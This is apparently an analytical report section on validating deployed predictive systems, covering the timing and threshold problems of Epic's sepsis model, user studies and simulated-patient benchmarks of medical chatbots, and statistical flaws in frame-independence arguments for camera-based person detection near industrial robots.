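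The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This makes sense because many very ill patients have abnormal heart rates and blood tests whether or not they have sepsis. In two county emergency departments in Texas, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within the next six hours and a median warning time of zero minutes.

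Neither explanation accounts for a model that raises the alarm only after doctors have started to act, so researchers had to look at when each score was calculated.

### Scores from before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They gave each hospitalisation the highest score it had reached before a cut-off time T:

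score for the hospitalisation = max s(t), over all times t before T

They then changed only T, keeping the same model, patients and definition of sepsis. The first signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test, which helps show whether organs are getting enough oxygen.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Alarms that were right |
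|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment, too | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores calculated after patients already met the sepsis criteria, which are no use as a warning. A hospital could have obtained this figure from its own records and wrongly concluded that the model worked well. The AUC in the second row is close to the 0.63 that Wong, Otles and colleagues had found, but it isn't a fair test either, because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases staff had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotic orders came a median of 55 minutes earlier. In the third row, 5% of alarms were right and 4.9% of patients had sepsis, so the alarms were about as accurate as picking patients at random.

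An early score is also based on less information. Before the first sign of treatment, a typical record contained 22 orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 loss came from the shortage of early information and 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians' orders.

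An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, which is odd for a model that uses heart rates and blood tests. The scoring method may be partly responsible. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, whereas patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and probably had more chances to receive a high score. Counting all scores up to discharge creates the opposite bias, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. The exact AUCs should therefore be treated with some caution, but the other two columns clearly show a loss of useful warnings.

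Test data can thus come from the right hospital and patients but the wrong times. The model is useful in the hours before anyone suspects sepsis, so the test data need to match those hours. Kamran's results show that timing alone can change the AUC by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but they don't show how much of that gap timing caused, because Epic used different patients and labels.

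### The arrival of COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, around the time of each system's first COVID-19 case. It used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

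| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer healthy patients. If all 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only patients without alerts had gone home, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 953 in 6,634, or 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, a 43% rise even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. Two weeks later, the daily total of alerts had passed 1,500.

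The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as it ranked other patients, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. If so, the main problem was the threshold, as it was in Grampian, but the cause was a change in the patients rather than a software update. A new threshold might not have been enough, because hospitals design their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, and even a correct alert can prompt the wrong treatment for a patient with a virus.

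### The redesigned model

Epic started work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition published in 2016. It defines sepsis as a suspected infection together with a marked worsening in organ function. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, based on company documents, reports that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before use. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

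*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a threshold for each at which the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
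|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median stay, all patients | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed to find 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site when both were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also performed nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, whereas the old version had failed under that restriction.

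The thresholds are less reassuring, because a score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, even after both had tuned the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and its staff could not have known this from Emory's results.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model found 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total. Faster blood tests might help such a hospital more than a better model would.

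Including many patients who are easy to classify can raise the AUC considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 for the new version, which ran silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, of whom only 0.3% had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The short stays at Emory and MetroHealth suggest that they also had many easy patients, which may partly explain why their AUCs were higher than Michigan's.

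Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis, which separates the effect of the label from everything else:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model had its highest AUC on a definition it had not been trained on, so a mismatch between training and test labels doesn't always lower AUC. But at a threshold of 9, 11.4% of alarms were right under Sepsis-3 and about 6% to 7% under the other two definitions, largely because those count fewer patients as cases. A hospital that buys the model to improve its quality reports should test it against SEP-1 and expect more false alarms than under Sepsis-3.

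Clinicians still influence the labels, because researchers applying Sepsis-3 to records usually treat an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis staff missed then counts as not having it, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. The new version may partly depend on clinicians' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they used only scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test.

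The Sepsis-3 onset time may also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At the threshold of 9 in Massachusetts, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. The two studies may have timed onset differently, and doctors reading a written case have fewer distractions than doctors on a ward. Still, a model's warning can come several hours before the official onset but after a good doctor would have started treatment.

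The evidence that the alerts help patients is weak. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the first version led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes in a study at MetroHealth. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A third study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts, but it was a before-and-after comparison that relied on billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives.

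### General models or local tests

*Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, takes the conventional view that external validation across diverse settings is essential for showing that a model works despite differences in patients, care and data quality. A model that passes in many kinds of hospital is a safer choice for another hospital, and hospitals without researchers can rely on the results. Outside researchers also have less reason than the vendor to choose a test that favors the model.

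Futoma and colleagues challenged this view in 2020, arguing that the demand for models that generalise everywhere is misguided and that a model may be useful in one hospital without working in another. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues give the statistical reasons in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). Patients and the ways staff measure things differ between places and change over time. Youssef and colleagues conclude in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep repeating the test. They add that external validation has become the deciding test mainly because studies of models in real use are rare.

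In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, accepts that a model based only on biology should work for everyone. For other models, he suggests that hospitals share the recipe for building the model and each make their own version. Sepsis models belong in the second group because their inputs and labels depend on when local doctors order tests. The second version of Epic's model follows this approach, so a published test at Emory covers a model that no other hospital runs, and a new customer can't know how well its own model works without testing it.

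The results in this case support local testing for setting thresholds and noticing changes such as the pandemic, but they give less support to replacing external validation with it. The Michigan study was both an external test of Epic's model and a local test for the hospital using it. Other hospitals learned from it to check when the alarms came, which many would not have thought to do. It would be wasteful to leave hundreds of hospitals to discover separately a design flaw that affects all of them.

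Small hospitals also have too few cases for a precise test. Two of the Massachusetts hospitals were critical access hospitals, a category for remote hospitals with no more than about 25 beds. Together they had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months. If each had half of them, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 73%. Narrowing that interval to five points either side would take about 370 cases, which one such hospital would need more than three years to collect. By then its patients, its laboratory and the model might have changed. The two hospitals could draw on data from their whole health system, which an independent hospital cannot do. A model trained on 250,000 of the system's encounters had an AUC of 0.89 on their patients.

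Testing also requires someone who can extract the records, apply a definition of sepsis to them and interpret the results. A small hospital can more easily monitor its alert rate. Doing so would have revealed the change in 2020 within weeks, but the alert rate has the same limits as the recall rate in breast screening.

### How many hospitals test

National surveys suggest that local testing is common but uneven. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of American hospitals in a study published in January 2025 used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that build their own models already employ people who can test them, and Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common in these hospitals, as well as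 in those that had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system.

A later survey is more encouraging overall. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US government's office for health technology, covers 2024. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 82% had tested the accuracy of at least some models on local data, and 71% had tested most or all of them, up from 63% a year earlier. Independent hospitals had made no such progress:

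| Hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | Independent | Part of a health system |
|---|---|---|
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Monitored most or all models in use | 38% | 62% |

The independent hospitals' figure for accuracy had been 44% in 2023. Only 37% of them use predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems, which limits the number of patients affected.

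The true figures are probably lower. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and 15% of those using models did not know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy. The survey also counted tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its health system had tested the model only on patients in a city. The survey had no question about how hospitals tested their models. A hospital that scored the first Epic model on every prediction up to discharge could truthfully have reported a local test, and in Michigan that test would have given an AUC of 0.87.

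## Medical chatbots tested on written cases and used by the public

Unlike the Epic model, whose inputs came from hospital staff, a medical chatbot gets its inputs from patients, who often don't know which symptoms matter. Its replies also affect what they type next. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

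Medical chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write from huge collections of text and now do well on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability benefits members of the public.

### The Oxford study

The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each included details unrelated to the illness, as a real patient's history would. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led them to choose it. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had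 listed the relevant conditions.

Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
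|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 56.3% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies that it named one in at most about 48% of cases.

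The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But chatbot users also did no better than the control group, who were people answering the same questions.

### What the written test left out

The table's second row shows two separate failures. The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, because they did not receive some of the necessary information. Users then left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers.

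Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. A study of 11,000 real health conversations, *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), also found that users leave out context and ask leading questions, so these habits aren't limited to people acting out a scenario.

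The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and GPT-4o told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told The New York Times (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences". A test with one fixed description of each illness can't show whether a model's advice changes with the wording.

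Users also had trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

### Conversations that depend on the system

In the earlier cases, the deployment distribution existed before the system arrived, at least in principle. A hospital's patients have the same lungs whichever model examines their X-rays. For a chatbot, each input is a conversation that the chatbot helps to produce. If u₁, u₂, … are the user's messages and r₁, r₂, … the replies, then

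P(conversation) = P(u₁) · M(r₁ | u₁) · P(u₂ | u₁, r₁) · M(r₂ | u₁, r₁, u₂) · …

P gives the probabilities of what users write, and M gives the probabilities of what the model replies. Replacing the model changes M, which changes the distribution of conversations even if the users are the same people. Conversations recorded with an old model are therefore a sample from the wrong distribution for testing a new one.

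In theory, reweighting could correct for this. If M′ describes the new model, the weight of each recorded conversation is

w = [M′(r₁ | u₁) / M(r₁ | u₁)] · [M′(r₂ | u₁, r₁, u₂) / M(r₂ | u₁, r₁, u₂)] · …

The terms for user behavior cancel out of the weights, so a tester wouldn't need to know how users behave. But the new model would almost never repeat the recorded replies word for word, so nearly all the weights would be close to zero. Counting replies with the same meaning as equal helps only a little. If the new model would give an equivalent reply half the time, only about 31 of 1,000 recorded conversations would still be usable after five replies.

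A Google experiment shows that the accuracy of a chatbot's diagnoses depends on how it conducts the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot with different instructions. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard questions from medical history-taking or with questions the model chose itself. On average, the four interviewing versions included the correct diagnosis among their five suggestions 27.6% more often than the user-led version. Accuracy did not differ significantly between standard questions and the model's own.

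In earlier work on the same idea, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued a chatbot's questions about their situation even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns. Interviewing users could therefore reduce the first of the two losses in the Oxford study without driving them away.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The models in the Oxford study are old. According to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026), OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, replied that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions and make far fewer of the common kinds of mistake. That is plausible for models tested without users, but Bean and colleagues doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily lead to better results with users.

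Breda and colleagues' results are the most encouraging sign of progress. The chatbot's five suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 77.7% of Fitbit users and 72.6% of a separate panel drawn from the general population. These figures aren't comparable with the 34.5% in the Oxford study, because they measure whether the chatbot listed the correct diagnosis, not what the user concluded. Both figures also rely on diagnoses that participants reported themselves, some perhaps wrongly, and only 1,228 of the Fitbit users (9%) reported one. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot.

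Google has also tried a diagnostic chatbot on patients at a clinic in Boston. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients talked to it up to five days before an appointment, and that its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News's *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. These patients had also already decided to see a doctor, whereas many people want a chatbot's help making that decision.

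ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, had much worse results. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. In 52% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% comes from only four cases, on which ChatGPT Health was wrong 33 times out of 64. Each case had 16 versions, which are far from independent, so the figure is much less certain than one based on 64 independent answers. It also gives every version equal weight, regardless of how often such messages occur in practice. On the basic versions of the four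 cases, ChatGPT Health was wrong once.

The original test also required the model to answer with one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic version of all 60 cases in several formats. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
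|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers recommended same-day care. The scoring placed that advice in the category "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the model asked the patient to check or report something that would determine whether they should seek more urgent care. A real patient could have replied, but the test ended there. The advice itself may also be a problem, since waiting for a same-day appointment could be too slow for someone with a severe asthma attack. Still, neither the 52% nor the 17% is a good estimate of how often a current chatbot fails the people who use it.

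None of these 2026 studies compared people using a current chatbot with people without one. Models probably make better use of a full description than they did in 2024, and a chatbot that interviews the user gets a fuller description. It is still unclear whether users now make better decisions.

### Simulated patients

Testing with people is slow, so many developers have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues checked this method by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, with 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real users.

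A simulation that overestimates users' accuracy could still be useful if it identified the scenarios in which real people go wrong. To test this, the researchers fitted a line for each model to predict real users' accuracy on a scenario from simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that real accuracy rises as fast as simulated accuracy. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for the course of action and −0.17 to −0.01 for conditions, so for conditions, real accuracy did not rise with simulated accuracy.

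These slopes are imprecise because each is based on only ten scenarios. The slopes for the course of action are also low partly because the simulated patients behaved so uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were right either every time or never, while real users' results were mixed. This uniformity is itself a defect, because a test needs to include the unusual user who leaves out the crucial symptom.

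A better simulator may not solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. On an index of similarity to human users, people scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes, which made the service agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored 67 or less. The tasks weren't medical, but many users in the Oxford study, unlike these simulated users, failed to give complete information at the start.

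*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared AI patients with people acting as patients with respiratory problems. The AI patients conveyed similar clinical content but expressed more negative emotion, whereas the customer-service simulators expressed too little frustration. The errors seem to vary with the task, so developers can't apply one standard correction. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression also differ from real ones.

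### Benchmarks made of conversations

Developers still have good reasons to use simulated conversations. The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench, which *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes as 5,000 synthetic conversations annotated by clinicians. Such conversations are closer than exam questions to the way patients write, and graders can credit a useful question as well as a correct answer. A developer can test every new version of a model on them and include as many rare emergencies as it likes, without putting patients at risk. Exam questions are a poor substitute. In the Oxford study, models scored above 80% on exam questions about some of the conditions, while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenarios.

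But HealthBench fixes the conversation up to the reply it grades, so it doesn't test how the model's own earlier replies would have changed the conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) has the same limitation, although it uses real patients' questions. It collects 2,437 fully answered threads from a Reddit forum where medical professionals respond to patients, so the patients' follow-up questions respond to what the professionals wrote rather than to a model's replies.

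Interactive benchmarks test chatbots in multi-turn conversations with simulated users. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a simulated patient answers the chatbot's questions from a clinical record and raises new topics from a script, usually at most one per turn. The simulated users in *SIM-UT* (2026) mention their symptoms gradually over up to ten turns and play down any risk that the chatbot identifies. Like the verification data in AMLAS, such tests are good for finding failures but not for estimating how common they are, because the designers decide how often the simulated users play down their symptoms.

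All these benchmarks also fail to measure what users decide to do. A chatbot could score full marks for an excellent reply, and the person reading it could still stay at home. Measuring users' decisions requires human participants. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with written scenarios, which put nobody in danger, and moving to more realistic conditions once a chatbot succeeds on those. The first step is inexpensive. They paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in all. The doctors' time and the software cost extra, but a company could reuse the scenarios each time it changed the model or its instructions.

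## Detecting people near industrial robots

A factory can protect its workers from a robot arm without any machine learning. A fence keeps them out, and a light barrier or laser scanner stops the arm when anything enters the space around it. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), a company announcement, describes a newer device of this kind that stops the robot if "someone or something" gets too close. Because such devices don't have to recognise people, they don't need training data that represents the people they protect. But they also stop the arm for harmless objects, such as the driverless vehicles that carry goods around many factories.

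*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a camera system intended to tell people from vehicles. The researchers, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich, consider a robot arm in a production hall where trained workers move about freely, sometimes carrying things such as tool boxes. The arm has to stop if a person comes near but carries on if a vehicle does, because the researchers don't count a collision between the two machines as a safety hazard. The dangerous error is therefore missing a person. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents the system as an addition to conventional safeguards like light barriers, and the institute still describes the safety of AI components as an open issue.

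### Writing the list of conditions

The researchers borrowed the format of their operational design domain (ODD) from PAS 1883, a British specification for automated vehicles. They sorted the conditions under three headings. "Environment" covers light, dust and temperature, "scenery" covers the layout of the hall and whatever might hide a person, and "dynamic elements" covers people, vehicles and carried objects. Each entry has limits and the assumptions behind them. The one on human speed contains the following:

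| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Human person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking 1,600 mm/s; arms and legs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
| Assumption | The limits hold for all staff whom the system protects |

Machine designers use the same two speeds to decide how far from a hazard to put a light barrier. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

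S = K · T + D_DS + Z

S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time the whole system needs to respond. The other two terms are allowances, for instance for reaching past the device. If the system takes half a second to respond, a walking person covers 0.8 m. The formula comes from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which does not address running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 2 m in the same half-second.

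With the same limits, the ODD excludes a worker who runs from a fire or trips towards the arm. That may be acceptable in a hall with trained staff, provided the factory enforces those limits.

The entry also gives no frequencies, so a tester can use it to check whether the data include people walking at full speed, but not whether the proportion of such people is right.

### Collecting the hard cases

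Kurzidem and colleagues recreated the scenario in their laboratory. They mounted three cameras on the ceiling to record colour and depth from different angles, so that a person hidden from one camera might be visible to another. They used publicly available detection models to recognise people and vehicles. They used the ODD to look for situations in which such models perform poorly, and recorded more images whenever a situation was too rare in the dataset or a new problem appeared.

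The resulting test set has 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people. The system missed 1,897 of these people, a false-negative rate of about 25%. The researchers sorted the dangerous situations into three groups, but they don't report how many misses fall into each.

One group of difficult cases is occlusion, as when a worker carries a box that hides most of the body from a camera. Another is unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe. Most public datasets for person detection show people walking or standing upright, so models trained on them may miss someone who is crouching or lying on the floor. The last group is unexpected appearance. For example, a fire-protection suit can change a worker's outline and colour so much that a model no longer recognises a person, and many training sets include little protective clothing.

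The researchers use the extra cameras to deal with occlusion. For unusual poses, they added conventional motion detection, which picks up movement without identifying what is moving. According to Fraunhofer IKS's page *PROTECT*, the project behind the study also relies on motion detection for people in protective gear. This seems a good complement to a learned model because it has no training data that could be unrepresentative. But it is weakest when a person keeps still, and a worker tying a shoe or lying injured may hardly move. It also can't distinguish a suited worker from a vehicle. If the system ignores movement around a recognised vehicle, it could ignore a worker walking beside one.

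Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes the institute's later design, which adds body-part detection, depth analysis and a check for out-of-distribution inputs. Adding detectors helps only if they fail on different people, and adding frames helps only if the detectors fail on different people from frame to frame.

### Nine frames in a row

The researchers' safety target is performance level b, a grade in the standards for machine controls, which they express as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100,000 hours. This is a modest target for a robot. The previous robot standard often required level d, two grades stricter, across the board, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview published by the sensor maker SICK.

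A system that misses a quarter of the people in its test images is nowhere near either level. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore suggest combining consecutive frames, so that the system misses a person only if it misses them in every frame of a group. If the misses are independent, then for a group of n frames

P(missed in all n frames) = 0.2518ⁿ

For nine frames this is about 0.000004, which is below 0.00001. The researchers warn that the argument works only if the frames are statistically independent and the model has no systematic errors. They then show two systematic errors: the worker tying a shoe and the worker behind a box.

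Assuming independence is unrealistic here, because nine frames at 25 frames a second span about a third of a second, and a crouching worker looks nearly the same in all of them. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar problem from the 1980s, when software engineers had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. It cites Knight and Leveson's finding that the failures were not independent, and Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for every version.

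The same reasoning applies to video frames. Let pᵢ be the chance that the system misses person i in a single frame. Even if the frames were independent for each person, the chance of missing a randomly chosen person n times in a row would be

average of pᵢⁿ ≥ (average of pᵢ)ⁿ

The two sides are equal only if everyone is equally hard to detect. The table shows four invented groups, each with a miss rate of 25% in single frames.

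| How the 25% arises | Share of people missed in all nine frames |
|---|---|
| Everyone missed in 25% of frames | 0.0004% |
| Half missed in 10% of frames, half in 40% | 0.013% |
| 5% always missed, everyone else in 21% of frames | 5% |
| 25% always missed, everyone else never | 25% |

Only the first row is below 0.001%, the limit that using nine frames was supposed to meet. The third row is 5,000 times that limit, and more frames would not reduce it, because the system misses the 5% however long it watches. Testing single frames can't distinguish these cases, but a developer with labelled video can easily do so by counting how many people the system misses for nine frames in a row.

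Another difficulty is that the target is a rate per hour, while 0.000004 is a probability per group of nine frames. Kurzidem and colleagues don't convert one into the other. This report's conversion assumes 25 frames a second and a person who is always near the arm. An hour then has 90,000 frames, or 10,000 separate groups of nine, and the expected number of missed groups is 10,000 × 0.000004 = 0.04 per hour. That is one every 25 hours, about 4,000 times the target. If someone is near the arm only 1% of the time, the rate is still about 40 times the target, although not every missed group would lead to a dangerous movement.

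If the frames were independent, this would be easy to fix, since groups of 15 frames would meet the hourly target even with a person always present. The dependence between frames is the more serious problem, and a formal bound on failures per hour has to account for it.

If the system waits for fifteen frames, the designer also has to add almost a metre to the distance S, because a worker can walk that far in the 0.6 seconds the frames take. Using more frames also increases false alarms. If a detector mistakes a vehicle for a person in 1% of frames, and these errors are independent, the arm will stop for about 9% of nine-frame groups with a vehicle in view, and avoiding such stops was the reason for using a learned detector.

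Errors from additional cameras are not independent either. A box may block only one camera's view, but all three cameras see the same fire-protection suit and may all miss the person wearing it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, treats independence more carefully. Its design has two detection channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies, which supports independence between hardware faults. The researchers regard independence between classification errors as still unproven, and propose a statistical test for it based on the pixels that were essential to each channel's result.

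### Representative tests and stress tests

The researchers deliberately filled the test set with difficult examples, so the 25% miss rate is not an estimate of how often the system would miss people in a factory. The rate would probably be much lower where most workers walk upright in ordinary clothes, but it could be higher in a foundry where everyone wears a heat-resistant suit.

A stress test like this one, similar to the verification data in AMLAS, is meant to find weaknesses. Its miss rate can differ greatly from that of a representative test, such as recordings from randomly chosen shifts, as a made-up example shows. In this example, a visit is one occasion when a person enters the area around the arm, and the system misses a visit if it doesn't detect the person in time to stop the arm.

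| Condition | Share of visits | Visits missed in this condition | Misses per 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and in full view | 95% | 0.02% | 19 |
| Crouching or bending | 4% | 1% | 40 |
| Mostly hidden by a load | 0.9% | 5% | 45 |
| Full protective suit | 0.1% | 40% | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 0.14% | 144 |

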